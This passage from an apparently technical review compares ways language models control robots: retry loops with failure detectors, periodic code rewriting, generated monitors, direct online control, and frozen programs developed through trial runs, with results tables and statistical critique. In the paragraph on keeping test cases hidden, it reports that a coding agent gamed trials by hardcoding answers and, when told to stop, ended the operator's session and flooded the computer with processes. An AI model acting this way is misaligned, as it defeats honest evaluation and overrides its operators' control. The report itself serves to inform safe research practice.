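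$$s = p\left[1 + (1-p)d + \big((1-p)d\big)^2\right],$$

and the chance of getting all three is $s^3$. With perfect detection, $d = 1$, this gives 0.92.

Real detectors are worse. In *Guardian*, Pacaud, Garcia and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to judge whether a robot's action had worked by comparing images from before and after it. Across four test sets, the model recognised 76% of failures, including 89% of imprecise grasps and pushes, but it also rejected 9% of successful actions. The last row of the table includes those false alarms, on the assumption that each one makes the robot drop the object and use up a try.

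| Check after each grasp | One object | All three |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.70 | 0.34 |
| Detects every miss | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Detects 89% of misses | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Detects 76% of misses | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Detects 76%, with 9% false alarms | 0.88 | 0.69 |

A retry loop can correct only the misses that its check detects, because the program moves on after the others. If the check detects 76% of misses, even unlimited tries would raise the result only from 0.72 to about 0.75.

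False alarms matter most when the robot would have succeeded anyway. Pacaud and colleagues tested a real arm on three tasks. Under normal conditions, it succeeded in 34 of 60 trials without a checker. Using a vision-language model with no training on robot failures as the checker reduced this to 28, while Guardian raised it to 44. When people moved or swapped objects during the run, the arm succeeded in only 9 of 60 trials without a checker, compared with 25 with the same vision-language model and 38 with Guardian.

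Detectors also do worse away from the data they were developed on. *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026) tested 13 of them on 2,197 recorded attempts from 14 sources. It measured balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of successes and failures that a detector identifies correctly, so guessing scores 0.50. The best model reached 0.77 and Guardian 0.63. On assembly tasks where success depends on contact, none exceeded 0.60. One of the best models tended to report success when the images were ambiguous, which can end a retry loop too early. The test did not include the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

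A generated program can often check whether the gripper is holding something by measuring the gap between its fingers, without using images. The program also needs a rule for when a check is inconclusive. Fu and colleagues published cube-lifting retry code that treats a grasp as failed when it cannot find the cube in the image. This rule risks marking a successful grasp as failed in order to avoid overlooking a real failure.

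The assumption of independent tries can fail too. If every miss came from an error that repeats exactly, three tries would succeed no more often than one, and the chance of getting all three objects would stay at 0.34. When Kumar's system added a grasp retry to its cube-stacking controller, the controller succeeded in 6 of 10 episodes, compared with 8 of 10 before. Ten episodes are too few to show that the retry did harm, but it clearly didn't solve the problem. The model found that the second try used the same sideways correction as the first and so repeated the miss. Its first attempt to vary the correction also shifted where the cube was set down, because both parts of the code used the same variable. Once the model had separated them, success reached 83%.

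### Failures without a branch

Feedback code can handle some causes of failure that nobody listed. The red-block loop works whether the block slipped, rolled or was moved by a person, because each move depends only on the block's current position. The loop fails when moving the block 5 cm to the right is the wrong response, for example if the block has fallen off the table. A time limit, which Kumar's controllers had for each phase, ends a pointless loop but doesn't supply a better action.

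This can happen even when a program reads the box's position ten times a second, as in HuGo's box-lifting task with its less accurate whole-body controller. The generated code often moved the hands straight to the width of the box without first going around it, which knocked the box off its stand. The model's reviews mentioned that the box had been pushed off but did not connect this to the path of the arms, so no revision fixed it. The commands available to the program were sufficient for the task, and a short hint about the geometry raised the success rate from 25% to 72%.

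Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a working branch. Kumar's stacking controller eventually reached a 91% success rate, and in the remaining failures the gripper's fingers bumped the lower cube while placing the upper one. The model identified this cause but found no way to place the cube without the bump. The final version had also stopped updating the lower cube's position once placement began, a change that improved the success rate but left the code unable to register the bump.

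If the model is still available, it can add the missing branch after the first failure. Chu and colleagues describe a simulated hot-dog task in which a sausage slipped from the gripper and the agent rewrote its lifting program to check the finger gap at four heights.

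## Deciding when to call the model again during a run

A model can add a missing branch in time only if the harness calls it again before the episode ends. Harnesses differ in when they make this call, and the timing determines how soon the model receives information about a failure and how long the robot waits for the model.

| When the harness calls the model | What runs between calls | When the model can learn of a failure |
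|---|---|---|
| Once, before the run | One program for the whole episode | Not during the episode |
| At fixed intervals | A program that reads the sensors | At the next interval |
| After each complete motion | One ready-made routine, such as pick-and-place | When the motion ends |
| When a monitor raises an alarm | A program or trained policy, watched by checking code | As soon as a check fails, if a check covers the failure |
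| Before every movement | One move to a chosen pose | After that move |

Suppose an episode has $T$ steps, the harness calls the model at fixed intervals of $K$ steps, and each call takes $\tau$ seconds. The calls then take $\tau T/K$ seconds in total. If a failure occurs at a random moment, the next call comes $K/2$ steps later on average. Halving $K$ halves that delay but doubles the time spent on calls.

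### Rewriting the code every 50 steps

The VLCP experiment ran episodes of $T = 500$ steps and called the model every $K = 50$ steps. At a median of 18.8 seconds per call, the robot spends about 190 seconds per episode waiting for the model, and the next call comes an average of 25 steps after a failure. Calling the model every 10 steps would cut that average to 5 steps but raise the waiting time to almost 16 minutes per episode. Naouali and colleagues did not test other intervals.

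At each call, GPT-5.5 received the code it had written for the last 50 steps, the commands that code had sent, camera images from before and after, and the current positions of the arm and objects. It then wrote the next function. Each of the 57 tasks had one episode per condition.

| Tasks | Written once | Rewritten every 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Picking up an object | 1 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Kitchen scenes | 1 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
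| Living-room scenes | 0 of 17 | 4 of 17 |
| All | 2 of 57 (3.5%) | 20 of 57 (35.1%) |

The overall difference is too large to be due to chance. The paper reports that the 95% confidence intervals do not overlap in any of the three groups, but intervals calculated from these counts do overlap for the picking tasks (31–83% against 2–40%) and the living-room tasks (10–47% against 0–18%).

Both conditions had sensor feedback, as the first section noted, so the gap reflects code revision and the extra calls it required.

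Naouali and colleagues also measured how often the robot recovered from a failed grasp after a rewrite. Of 75 pick-and-place episodes with rewriting, 55 contained at least one failed grasp. In 15 of those 55 (27.3%), the robot later lifted the object, typically three rewrites after the miss. Three rewrites take up 150 of the 500 steps, which leaves less time to place the object.

The 27.3% may include some grasps that never failed. The analysis counted a grasp as failed if the closed gripper was within 13 cm of the object and the object was still on the surface when a 50-step block ended. It would therefore also count a good grasp as failed if the block ended just before the next function lifted the object.

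The paper gives the written-once function a recovery rate of zero "by construction" because it never observes the scene again. The model doesn't, but the simulator called the function with fresh readings 500 times. Those readings included the exact position of every relevant object, which is privileged state. A function could therefore have compared the object's height before and after a lift and tried again if the object had not risen, without depending on a camera or failure detector that might be wrong. Measurement is needed to determine whether any of the written-once functions did this.

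### What the written-once function was asked to do

The prompt's single-phase examples may explain part of the 3.5%. One closes the gripper on a milk carton and leaves the lifting to a later function. The model was also told in the prompt that each function "only needs to handle the *next* phase of the task". With rewriting, the model supplies a later function within 50 steps, but a function written only once would, if it followed the example, hold the carton until the episode ended.

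Naouali and colleagues report no change to the prompt for the written-once runs. The prompt let a function store its current phase, so the model could have written one that covered the whole task, but the instructions favored a function that covered only part of it. All 778 functions generated in the study compiled, so malformed code is not the explanation, though some errors occurred at runtime.

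Choi and colleagues' humanoid programs, described in the previous section, had the same form but were written to cover whole tasks. Even their first drafts succeeded in 45% to 100% of trials on five tasks. The robots and tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but those scores suggest that 3.5% is not typical of a control function written once. A fairer test would ask the model for code covering every phase of the task in the written-once condition and keep everything else the same.

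The 35.1% was also measured with exact positions, so it may not apply to real robots, where errors in locating objects cause many failures. Rewriting might help more when the first estimate of a position is wrong, or less if the model has to diagnose the failure from the same faulty estimate.

### Returning to the model after each motion

Ge and colleagues made a cleaner comparison with their system URAI, using five tasks from RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark for a two-armed robot. An agent could call thirteen tools, each of which carried out a complete motion, such as pouring, pushing a button, or picking up an object and placing it. In one condition, the agent chose one tool at a time and read the result before choosing the next. The harness rejected any call based on an image taken before the robot last moved, so the agent had to look again between motions.

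In the other condition, the agent first inspected the scene, measured depths and tested tools without moving the robot. It then wrote one Python program that called the same tools and ran without the model. The program could measure depths again and branch on the tools' results, so it was more than an open-loop plan.

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra each attempted every task five times in both conditions. The table adds their results together.

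| Task | Program written in advance | Model decides after each motion |
|---|---|---|
| Pour liquid into a cup | 2 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Pour balls into a vase | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| Fold clothes | 0 of 10 | 2 of 10 |
| Swap two blocks | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Stack blocks | 5 of 10 | 7 of 10 |
| All | 12 of 50 | 28 of 50 |

Because the models, tools and starting layouts matched, the episodes can be compared in pairs. In 17 pairs only the agent that decided after each motion succeeded, and in one pair only the program did. Half of the overall gap comes from the block-swapping task, which takes three moves with a button press after each, so an early error ruins the later steps. On the remaining tasks, the agent still succeeded 19 times and the program 11 times.

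The comparison shows the value of keeping the model involved between motions, but some of the gap may come from the program's inability to interpret images rather than from the lack of a model to decide what to do next. The agent could look at each new image. The program could not call any model and had only Python's standard library and NumPy, so in practice it had to rely on depth measurements and the tools' replies. A program with a segmentation function, like those in CaP-X, could have checked where a block had landed.

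The program also had to work the first time it moved the robot. Li and colleagues describe programs that were developed over many trial runs and then frozen, and that beat agents making decisions during the run.

Five episodes per model and task are too few to rank the tasks. A model that succeeds in three of five could have a true success rate from about 23% to 88%. The data support the claim that deciding after each motion helped across this set of tasks, but they don't establish that it helped with pouring in particular or helped one model more than the other.

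*RACaP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a model making corrections between motions. Its system also calls ready-made tools one at a time and writes no code during the run. In one episode, the robot had to move a bowl from a stove to a plate, but it put the bowl down 19.5 cm from the target. The model repeated the pick-and-place twice with corrections, reducing the error to 6.3 cm and then to 3.2 cm. It then used a short push to bring the bowl within 2 cm of the target.

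A `while` loop could have made the first two corrections, since each used a measured offset to adjust the next attempt. Switching from lifting to pushing would have needed a branch that someone had thought of in advance.

### Waiting for an alarm

If most motions succeed, calling the model after each one wastes time. In *Code-as-Monitor* (Zhou, Su and colleagues, 2024), a model writes code that monitors the robot and calls the model again only when something goes wrong.

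At the start of each subgoal, GPT-4o lists the conditions that must hold during the motion and those that must hold at the end. A segmentation model finds the relevant parts of the scene and reduces them to a few points, lines or surfaces in 3D. GPT-4o then writes a function that tests the conditions, and a tracking model keeps supplying it with new positions. For carrying a lobster in a pan, the function might look like this:

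```
def check(pan, lobster):                  # tracked 3D points
    if tilt(pan) > 15:                    # degrees from level
        return False, "the pan is tilting"
    if distance(pan, lobster) > 0.15:     # metres
        return False, "the lobster has left the pan"
    return True, ""
```

The first test can prevent a failure, while the second can only detect one that has already happened. When either test fails, the robot stops, and GPT-4o receives the message and plans again. The monitor is closed-loop code, but something else, such as a trained policy, moves the arm.

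A monitor needs code only to detect a failure, because the model works out the response afterwards, whereas a retry loop also needs code for the response.

Zhou and colleagues tested the idea on simulated block stacking, where the gripper dropped its block with probability $p$ at each step. CLIPort, the trained policy that Liang and colleagues had compared with generated code, controlled the arm. Zhou and colleagues ran 60 episodes per setting and gave the robot 70 seconds to finish each stack.

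| Checking method | Success, $p = 0.15$ | Success, $p = 0.3$ | Average time, $p = 0.3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 57% | 22% | – |
| Model checks after each subgoal | 82% | 75% | 42.8 s |
| Model checks repeatedly during motion | 83% | 77% | 34.2 s |
| Generated monitor | 95% | 88% | 25.4 s |

Most of the improvement came from having any check at all. At the higher drop rate, a check after each subgoal raised success from 22% to 75%, and the monitor succeeded in 7 more episodes out of 60 than repeated checks by a model. The monitor was also faster because it detected a dropped block without waiting for a model to process an image. When no blocks were dropped, every method succeeded in every episode and took 13.4 seconds, so the monitor did not slow down an easy task with false alarms.

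Checking more often helped little when the checks were unreliable. The model that processed images during the motion sometimes wrongly detected that a block had fallen off the stack, so the robot repeated work it had already done. That model dates from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones may be more accurate, but they would still be slower than a check written as a few lines of arithmetic.

A monitor detects only what its conditions describe and its tracker can observe. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a gripper that pulls a drawer in the wrong direction. Nothing moves, so the monitor has no displacement to detect. It would also miss water still running from a tap that the robot had only partly closed. Calling the model at fixed intervals doesn't require anyone to have foreseen the failure, although the model still has to recognise it.

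### Letting the model choose every movement

At the far end of the range, the only program running between calls is the software that carries out each move. In *An Unexpected Robot Policy*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra this way on all 42 RoboDojo tasks, with 50 episodes per task. At every turn, the model saw images from three cameras and chose target positions for one or both hands. After the move, it received feedback on how far each hand was from its target. It had at most 100 calls per episode.

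GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 472 of 2,100 episodes (22.5%), while the best of the 40 trained policies on the public leaderboard in early September 2026 averaged 19.3%. With the same interface, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 0.9% of episodes and DeepSeek-Flash in 1.9%, so the method's success depended heavily on the model.

GPT-6 Astra's success rate varied widely by task. It was 60% for pushing a T-shaped block into place, where no trained policy exceeded 1%, but zero for inserting tubes into a rack, where the best trained policy reached 59%. It averaged 4% on the eight precision tasks. Some attempts failed even though the model had interpreted the task correctly, for example when it knocked over a tower while reaching for the next block.

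Frequent calls let the model correct mistaken assumptions. Zhang and colleagues took eight scenes in which it had already picked up the right object and secretly changed the setup. The model succeeded in all eight with the camera images upside down, and in four with the signs of all the coordinates reversed. In one of those four, it wrote on its fifth call that it had confused forwards and backwards, and it picked up the object after 19 calls. The tool description showed the reversed coordinate limits, which may have helped. A fixed program would have needed a test for reversed axes, which few programmers would think to write.

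When every move had a random error averaging 10 cm, the model succeeded in three of the eight scenes. Feedback on each error did not always help, because the next correction had a new error.

The same model scored much higher than 22.5% with a different interface. *HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng et al., 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra tools for finding and measuring objects and let it write a short Python program at each turn. The model scored 69.9% on RoboDojo with no task-specific help, and 85.0% when most tasks came with about a page of written advice. The evaluation used fewer episodes than the official protocol requires, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

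HexaShell also interrupts a program if a motion stalls or the gripper loses its object. The harness cancels the remaining motions and calls the model again, so the model can put several motions in one short program without committing to all of them.

Ge and colleagues compared tools that carry out a complete motion with direct control, in which the model chooses each hand position, on the same five tasks. Across four models, success was 53% with the tools and 18% with direct control. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained the most from the tools, rising from 8% to 48%. The block-swapping tools did more of their task than the other tools did of theirs, but with that task excluded, success was still 42.5% with tools and 22.5% with direct control. Deciding more often did not make these agents more successful, probably because each decision also required them to get the details of a movement right.

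### The price in seconds and calls

The next table compares how long these arrangements take. The URAI runs all used GPT-6 Astra, and their times include the robot's movement. The VLCP figure covers only the time spent waiting for the model. The tasks also differ, so only rows from the same study can be compared directly.

| System | When the harness calls the model | Calls per episode | Time per episode | Success |
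|---|---|---|---|---|
| VLCP | Every 50 steps | 10 | about 190 s | 35% |
| CaP-X, on LIBERO-PRO | After each program | 13.0 | 845 s | 13% |
| RACaP, on LIBERO-PRO | After each tool call | 15.9 | 380 s | 45% |
| URAI, program in advance | Before the run | – | 420 s | 24% |
| URAI, complete motions | After each motion | 5.6 motions | 564 s | 52% |
| URAI, direct control | Before every movement | 21.0 motions | 828 s | 16% |

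RACaP made more calls than CaP-X but took less than half the time, and it cost $0.24 per episode instead of $0.68. Its calls were shorter because the model only chose a tool and filled in its settings, whereas in CaP-X it wrote and repaired programs. Li, Zhang and colleagues ran both systems with GPT-5.5 and a limit of 1,000 seconds, which the median CaP-X episode nearly reached. They cite much lower times from the original CaP-X work, 6.8 to 23.8 seconds per round of coding and 61 to 114 seconds per trial, so the time the same method takes varies widely with the model and the tasks.

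RACaP's advantage depended on having suitable tools. On Robosuite, a simulator with different robots and controllers, its tools carried over poorly, and it succeeded in 6 of 35 episodes, compared with 9 for CaP-X, which could write new code. RACaP was still faster, taking 45 seconds to CaP-X's 82.

Writing one program in advance, instead of deciding after each motion, does not always save time. It shortened the URAI episode from 9.4 minutes to 7.0 with GPT-6 Astra, but lengthened it from 13.4 minutes to 15.1 with Claude Opus 5.5 and used almost twice as many output tokens. The model had to reason through every contingency beforehand, for a program that ran only once.

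Smaller models can shorten each call. Li, Zhang and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy GPT-5.6's choices of tools in RACaP, which cut the average decision time from 9.9 seconds to 0.75. They present this as a gain in speed rather than success.

### Tasks that cannot wait

These delays don't show up in many simulations. HexaShell pauses the simulated world while the model runs, so the objects stay where they were in the last image. A real robot can wait for the model only if nothing important in the scene changes in the meantime. GPT-6 Astra can play tic-tac-toe on a real board through URAI, at about five minutes a game, because the pieces stay still between turns and the human opponent is willing to wait.

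On a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm per second, an object travels almost 2 metres during one 18.8-second rewrite. Even with RACaP's small model, which takes 0.75 seconds, the object would have moved 7.5 cm from the position used for the decision. A local program could track the object and leave the model to choose which object to pick.

Stopping can also be the wrong response to an alarm. If a monitor freezes the arm while it is pouring tea, the tea keeps flowing until the model replies, so the program needs a safe action to take first, such as turning the pot upright. Keeping the old program running during the call avoids a sudden stop, but the model then writes the replacement for a scene that has since changed.

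Slow decisions can be dangerous even when nothing in the scene is moving. Zhang and colleagues abandoned their official real-robot test of GPT-6 Astra after the model repeatedly commanded unsafe movements. Some of these damaged the equipment, though no one was hurt. The model received feedback on each movement only after the robot had made it.

Drones can tolerate the least delay, because they have to keep flying while they wait for the model's output. According to Li and colleagues, developers of aerial systems therefore refine the program in simulation before the flight or restrict the model to commands that have already passed a check.

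## Developing a program in advance and running it without the model

A language model that is too slow to fly a drone can still write a program in advance to fly it. The model writes a first version, runs it, examines what went wrong and revises the code as often as the budget allows. The final program no longer changes and runs without the model.

In the previous section, programs written in one go lost to models that made decisions during the run. Programs developed through many rounds of testing and then frozen have beaten such models. These results are the strongest evidence so far that generated code can be the whole controller above the level of the motors.

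### From first version to frozen program

Kuroki and colleagues worked on four tasks in RoboCasa, a simulated kitchen: turning off a tap, opening a drawer, moving an object from the counter to the sink, and starting a microwave. For each task they set aside 10 starting states for training, 10 for validation and 30 for testing. GPT-6 Astra wrote a first version from the instruction, a description of the robot's interface and ten successful demonstrations. The rest of the procedure amounts to this:

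```
versions = [first_version]
for generation in (2, 3, 4, 5):
    parent = best(versions, training_cases)
    traces = run(parent, training_cases)
    versions.append(revise(parent, traces))
frozen = best(versions, validation_cases)
score  = run(frozen, test_cases)
```

The traces from the training cases contained the program's observations and commands, the outcomes, and any error messages. For the validation cases, the model received only the number of successful runs, so it could not write code for particular cases.

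The final test needs new cases because choosing the best of several versions favors lucky ones. Suppose all five versions have a true success rate of 50%. If their results are independent, the best score on ten validation cases will average about 68%. Measuring the chosen version on the 30 test cases removes this bias.

Keeping cases hidden also guards against cheating. In *RHO*, Elmaaroufi, Svegliato and colleagues (2026) describe an early run in which they told a coding agent to stop hardcoding answers to individual trials. The agent instead ended the operator's login session and flooded the computer with processes. The researchers now keep the scoring code and the lists of cases out of the agent's reach.

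How well a model can improve a program after a failed run depends on what the harness records. In *PyRUA-REAL* (Wang, Bi and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra wrote programs for four simulated tasks and revised each one five times. When it received only basic reports of the outcome, number of actions and timing, the final programs succeeded in 15% of test runs. Adding numerical records of the robot and the exact object positions raised this to 46%, while adding video and joint recordings instead raised it to 54%. Each result comes from one development session per task, so the ranking of the last two could be due to chance. Only the model revising the code received the exact positions, which shows that privileged state can help during development without the finished program depending on it.

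A program's check for success can be faulty. On a real tic-tac-toe board, one of Wang and colleagues' programs rejected a good placement because it measured an error of 80.6 mm. The agent opened the image and saw five rings, but the program had detected only four because it had merged two that were touching. After the agent corrected the detector, the same image gave an error of 5.7 mm, so the arm's motion did not need to change.

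### Why freezing wins here and lost before

Kuroki and colleagues compared the first and selected versions of the program with GPT-6 Astra acting online, where the model chose its actions during the episode, using about 53 calls. All three had the same demonstrations and the same kinds of observation.

| Task | First version | Selected version | Model acting online |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turn off tap | 33% | 57% | 70% |
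| Open drawer | 3% | 70% | 50% |
| Move object to sink | 27% | 77% | 60% |
| Start microwave | 50% | 53% | 27% |
| Mean | 28.3% | 64.2% | 51.7% |

The first versions scored 23 points below the online model, but the selected versions, after at most four revisions, scored 12.5 points above it. The programs in VLCP and URAI had to work without any earlier trial runs, which probably explains the opposite results there. A model acting online can correct a wrong assumption when the robot first misses. A program written once repeats the assumption in every episode, while a program developed through trial runs may already have failed because of it and been revised.

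With 120 test episodes per condition, the rise from 34 to 77 successes is much larger than chance would explain, but the lead of 77 over 62 is only borderline significant. The frozen programs also had an advantage in experience, because the online model had not practised on the training cases. A fairer comparison would give the online model notes from the same runs. Such notes can help a lot, as the written advice in HexaShell did.

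Elmaaroufi and colleagues found a similar gap between drafts and developed programs on the seven CaP-Bench tasks. They gave coding agents one session to write a solution for all seven, with no limit on turns or test runs. The agents stopped early, and their programs succeeded in 13% to 30% of trials, depending on the model. A search over 200 generations raised the success rate to 70.0%.

Each generation starts from an existing version. A coding agent edits it, tries it in the simulator and submits a new version, which survives only if it earns more reward on a small batch of training cases. The search keeps any version that is the best so far on at least one validation case, even if its average is poor, because the final version may descend from one that was good at a single task. At the end, the version with the highest average validation reward becomes the frozen program.

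The frozen program succeeded in 70% of its 700 trials. CaP-Agent0, which could call its model up to 66 times per trial, had scored 68.3% on the same tasks, a difference too small to matter. Seventy of the program's trials had also served as training cases, but even if it succeeded in all of those, it succeeded in two-thirds of the others. It therefore roughly matched the agent without any model writing code during the trial.

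The frozen program passed an object between two arms in 86% of trials, compared with 20% for CaP-Agent0, but it re-stacked cubes in only 54%, compared with 89% for CaP-Agent0. Both almost always failed to fit the nut over the peg.

The search also produced feedback code that earlier programs often lacked. The best program checks that the arm can reach both the grasp and the lifted position before it accepts a grasp. It also compares the results of two object detectors. When a check shows that an action failed, the program computes a new plan instead of repeating the old one.

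*PyRUA-Dex* (2026) extends the comparison to robots with two multi-fingered hands. Within the benchmark's step limit, its frozen programs succeeded 2.4 times as often as GPT-6 Astra acting online.

### What a frozen program needs to observe

The 64.2% result in the kitchen depended on privileged state. The simulator labelled every pixel with its object or part, so the program never had to recognise a drawer handle. Kuroki and colleagues developed new programs with different observations, using fewer cases and only three generations.

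| Observations | Success |
|---|---|
| Images, depth, exact labels and contact signals | 65.0% |
| Without depth | 67.5% |
| Without contact signals | 70.0% |
| Without exact labels | 35.0% |
| Camera images alone | 22.5% |

Each figure covers 40 test episodes and one development run per task, so the small differences among the first three rows mean little. Without the labels, success fell by almost half. Better recognition software might recover some of this loss, but the experiment did not test any.

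Depth mattered more in the tasks that *Scaling Online Exploration for Robot Agents* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used to compare the two kinds of camera. In four matched pairs of development sessions, programs with depth scored 31.1% on average and programs with colour images alone scored 13.8%. One task was to put bread in a toaster and press its lever. Both programs contained feedback, but only the one with depth measured how far the lever had moved. The other pressed the lever to a fixed height, and 36 of its 45 test episodes failed at that step.

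Frozen programs can also work without labels from a simulator. Kuroki and colleagues had Claude Opus 5.5 develop programs in simulation for a real Unitree G1 humanoid. These relied on robot state and depth, and a separate model picked out the target in the image. The programs ran 50 times a second above a whole-body controller. After people adjusted a few settings, such as target distances, the robot closed a drawer in 4 of 5 trials and a refrigerator in 3 of 5, and walked to the right place in 4 of 5.

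### A controller made only of code

The programs of Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Turing Machines*, call no vision-language model, VLA or segmentation network when they run. Claude Opus 5.5 agents wrote them for the RoboDojo tasks. They receive three ordinary camera images, the robot's joint and gripper state, and the instruction. At each step they compute

$$(x_{t+1}, a_t) = F_\theta(x_t, o_t).$$

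This is the formula from the first section with different letters. The code $\theta$ stays fixed, and the memory $x_t$ consists of ordinary variables for the position and size of each object, the poses the arms can reach, the current stage and the number of retries. In one task, the robot covers three coloured cubes with identical cups and then uncovers them in a given order. The program stores the colour under each cup before the cube disappears from view and looks it up later.

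Positions come from geometry. A pixel at the foot of an object defines a ray from the camera at $c$ in direction $d$. Points on the ray have the form $c + \lambda d$, and the ray meets a table of height $z_0$ where

$$\lambda = \frac{z_0 - c_z}{d_z}.$$

The program places the object's known 3D shape near that point and adjusts its position and rotation until it best matches the image. The method requires an accurate table height. For a ray descending at 45 degrees, an error of 1 cm in $z_0$ shifts the computed point sideways by 1 cm.

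During development, the agents tried many edits in parallel. Let $J_q(\theta; V_q)$ be the number of successes on the validation cases $V_q$ for task $q$. The system accepted an edit $\Delta$ only if

$$J_q(\theta + \Delta; V_q) \ge J_q(\theta; V_q) + \epsilon_q.$$

Running the same program twice could change the count by one to three episodes, so Hu and colleagues set the margin $\epsilon_q$ at four to reduce the chance of accepting a useless edit by luck. This seems to have worked, since on standard layouts the programs scored nearly as high on test cases (74.9%) as on validation cases (76.7%).

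Over all 42 tasks, the programs succeeded in 70.24% of test episodes. The next best entry on the leaderboard, an agent directing a VLA, succeeded in 31.38%. HexaShell, which keeps a model in the loop, came much closer, at 69.9%. The programs did best on memory tasks, at 89.9%, and worst on long ones, at 56.4%. Two tasks had no working program and counted as zero. Wang and colleagues report an average of about 84% for their own frozen programs, but this conflicts with their results by group. They give 41% for generalization, 74% for precision and 56% for long tasks, so even perfect scores in the other two groups would give an average of only 74%.

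The median control step takes 0.3 milliseconds because most steps only output the next part of a motion the program has already planned. A typical episode has 352 steps, and the roughly 25 in which the program processes images and plans take up 99.4% of the computing time. The program is therefore closed-loop from one motion to the next, but within each motion it largely carries out an existing plan.

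In Hu and colleagues' validation episodes, the program was better at detecting problems than at responding to them. Of the episodes where something went wrong, it detected the problem in 76%, but only 12% ended in success. It tried another method in 34%, and in another 42% it stopped and reported the problem, usually because it had no other method to try. New attempts rescued 48% of the episodes in which the robot dropped an object while carrying it, but only 17% of those with a missed or slipping grasp.

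More accurate measurements would also help. In one comparison, the same code succeeded in 63% of episodes with its own measurements and in 83% with exact positions from the simulator. Hu and colleagues classified the failures by the smallest change that would have prevented them. They attributed 62% to perception or contact, such as mistaking a dartboard for a headset or letting a shirt slip from the gripper, and 37% to the program's logic. One program stopped after a single push because it had no code to act on its own check, which showed that the cube was still turned the wrong way.

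The programs hard-code the camera parameters, the table height and the 3D shapes of the robot and objects, all of which RoboDojo publishes. On a real robot, someone would have to measure these and retune grip widths and carrying speeds. In the generalization tasks, success fell from 77.3% on standard layouts to 54.1% on layouts with new objects, rooms and distractors.

### Real arms

*ACE-CaP-0* (ACE-CaP Team, 2026) reports the largest test of frozen programs on real arms. Claude Opus 5.5 developed one program for each of eight tasks on a two-armed robot. During development, a person reset the scene for the model's trials at most ten times per task. Each frozen program then ran 30 times. The programs succeeded in 221 of 240 trials (92.1%), with results ranging from 25 of 30 for packing bread into a box to 30 of 30 for inserting a charger into a socket. Average times ranged from about one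 minute to just over two.

These programs read the cameras as they run, so they can adapt to where the objects are. No one moved an object partway through the reported trials, so the trials don't test how well the programs respond to a change during the run. A program that looked once and then moved without checking the cameras again could in principle pass some of these trials.

The team used the charger task to compare ways of developing a program. People could give the agent written advice, a video of a person doing the task by hand, or demonstrations in which they guided the robot's arms. The agent received this help either at the start or when it requested it.

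| Help for the agent | Simulation | Success | Development time | Output tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice, on request | None | 18 of 30 | 5.9 h | 0.86 million |
| Advice and human video, on request | None | 22 of 30 | 3.8 h | 0.75 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, at the start | None | 16 of 30 | 7.2 h | 1.16 million |
| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | None | 26 of 30 | 3.7 h | 0.73 million |
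| Advice and robot demonstrations, on request | When the agent wants it | 30 of 30 | 2.6 h | 1.09 million |
| Robot demonstrations, at the start | All revisions | 0 of 30 | 3.5 h | 1.86 million |

In the last row, the agent built a simulation from the real setup, refined its program there over ten rounds and transferred it to the robot. The program failed to grasp the plug, so it never reached the insertion. The simulated images were cleaner than the real ones, and the simulated depth camera lacked the real one's blind zone at close range, so the agent had fitted its code to measurements the real robot could not provide. A few physical trials would probably have exposed the problem, and the agent in the row above could run them at any time.

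Developing a program only in simulation doesn't always lead to this result, and the humanoid programs are an exception. Their tasks, closing a door and stopping in front of a refrigerator, tolerate larger errors than gripping a plug, and people had adjusted the programs for the real setting.

The smaller differences in the table are less certain because each row comes from a single development run. Thirty trials measure how reliable one program is, but not whether the same method would produce an equally good program next time. Huang and colleagues' results suggest that luck can matter a lot. On a task with a pair of glasses, a program from a session with 8 practice episodes succeeded in every test, while programs from separate sessions with 16 and 32 episodes succeeded in 55% and 93% of tests. Asking for demonstrations may well be better than receiving them at the start, since the agent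 can ask about the step that has just failed, but one run of each isn't enough to establish that.

### What development costs

Programs usually improve with more practice. Huang and colleagues developed programs for eleven simulated tasks with multi-fingered hands, and average success rose with the number of practice episodes.

| Practice episodes per task | Average success |
|---|---|
| 2 | 31.9% |
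| 4 | 44.8% |
| 8 | 86.9% |
| 16 | 91.3% |
| 32 | 96.7% |

Programs for other tasks improved more slowly. With randomised scenes, the toast program scored 2.5% after 16 episodes and 47.2% after 64, while a program for hanging mugs scored between 33% and 39% however long the agent practised. Model calls for all the experiments in the paper cost more than $100,000.

Practice on a real robot also takes up the robot's time and often a person's. Wang and colleagues' agents took between 1.5 hours (collecting blocks in a bowl) and 45 hours (pushing a T-shaped block into place) to reach their first complete success. The agents kept improving some programs after that. The time to build and dismantle a stack of five blocks fell from 285 to 156 seconds, and the estimated sideways error fell from 2.7 to 0.4 mm.

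Wang and colleagues also tried a second agent that had to approve each program before it ran on the robot. The median wait between one result and the next trial was 16.9 minutes with this reviewer and 3.4 minutes without it. In the reviewed phase, the agents spent 45 hours on a disk-stacking task without placing a disk on its peg. In the next phase, they placed one 2.8 hours after that phase's first grasp test, though by then they could draw on what they had learned.

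Their headline figure of 91.1% is an average over attempts made during development, while the code was still changing. It is therefore not the success rate of the finished programs and is not comparable to the 92.1% from *ACE-CaP-0*.

Developing a program in advance saves time overall only if the program runs often enough. If development takes $D$ minutes and each run then saves $s$ minutes, the savings equal the development time after $D/s$ runs. For the block stack, Wang and colleagues' frozen program took 3.0 minutes, including the reset. An agent that wrote code during the run took 13.7 minutes, including 10.6 minutes of thinking. At a saving of 10.7 minutes per run, it would take about 56 runs to make up for ten hours of development.

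The saving can be much larger when the model is slow. In Huang and colleagues' first success with a real air fryer, the agent opened the drawer, put in a banana and closed the drawer. This took 72 minutes of thinking and 3 minutes of robot time. The finished program needed 18 seconds of computing and, again, about 3 minutes of robot time.

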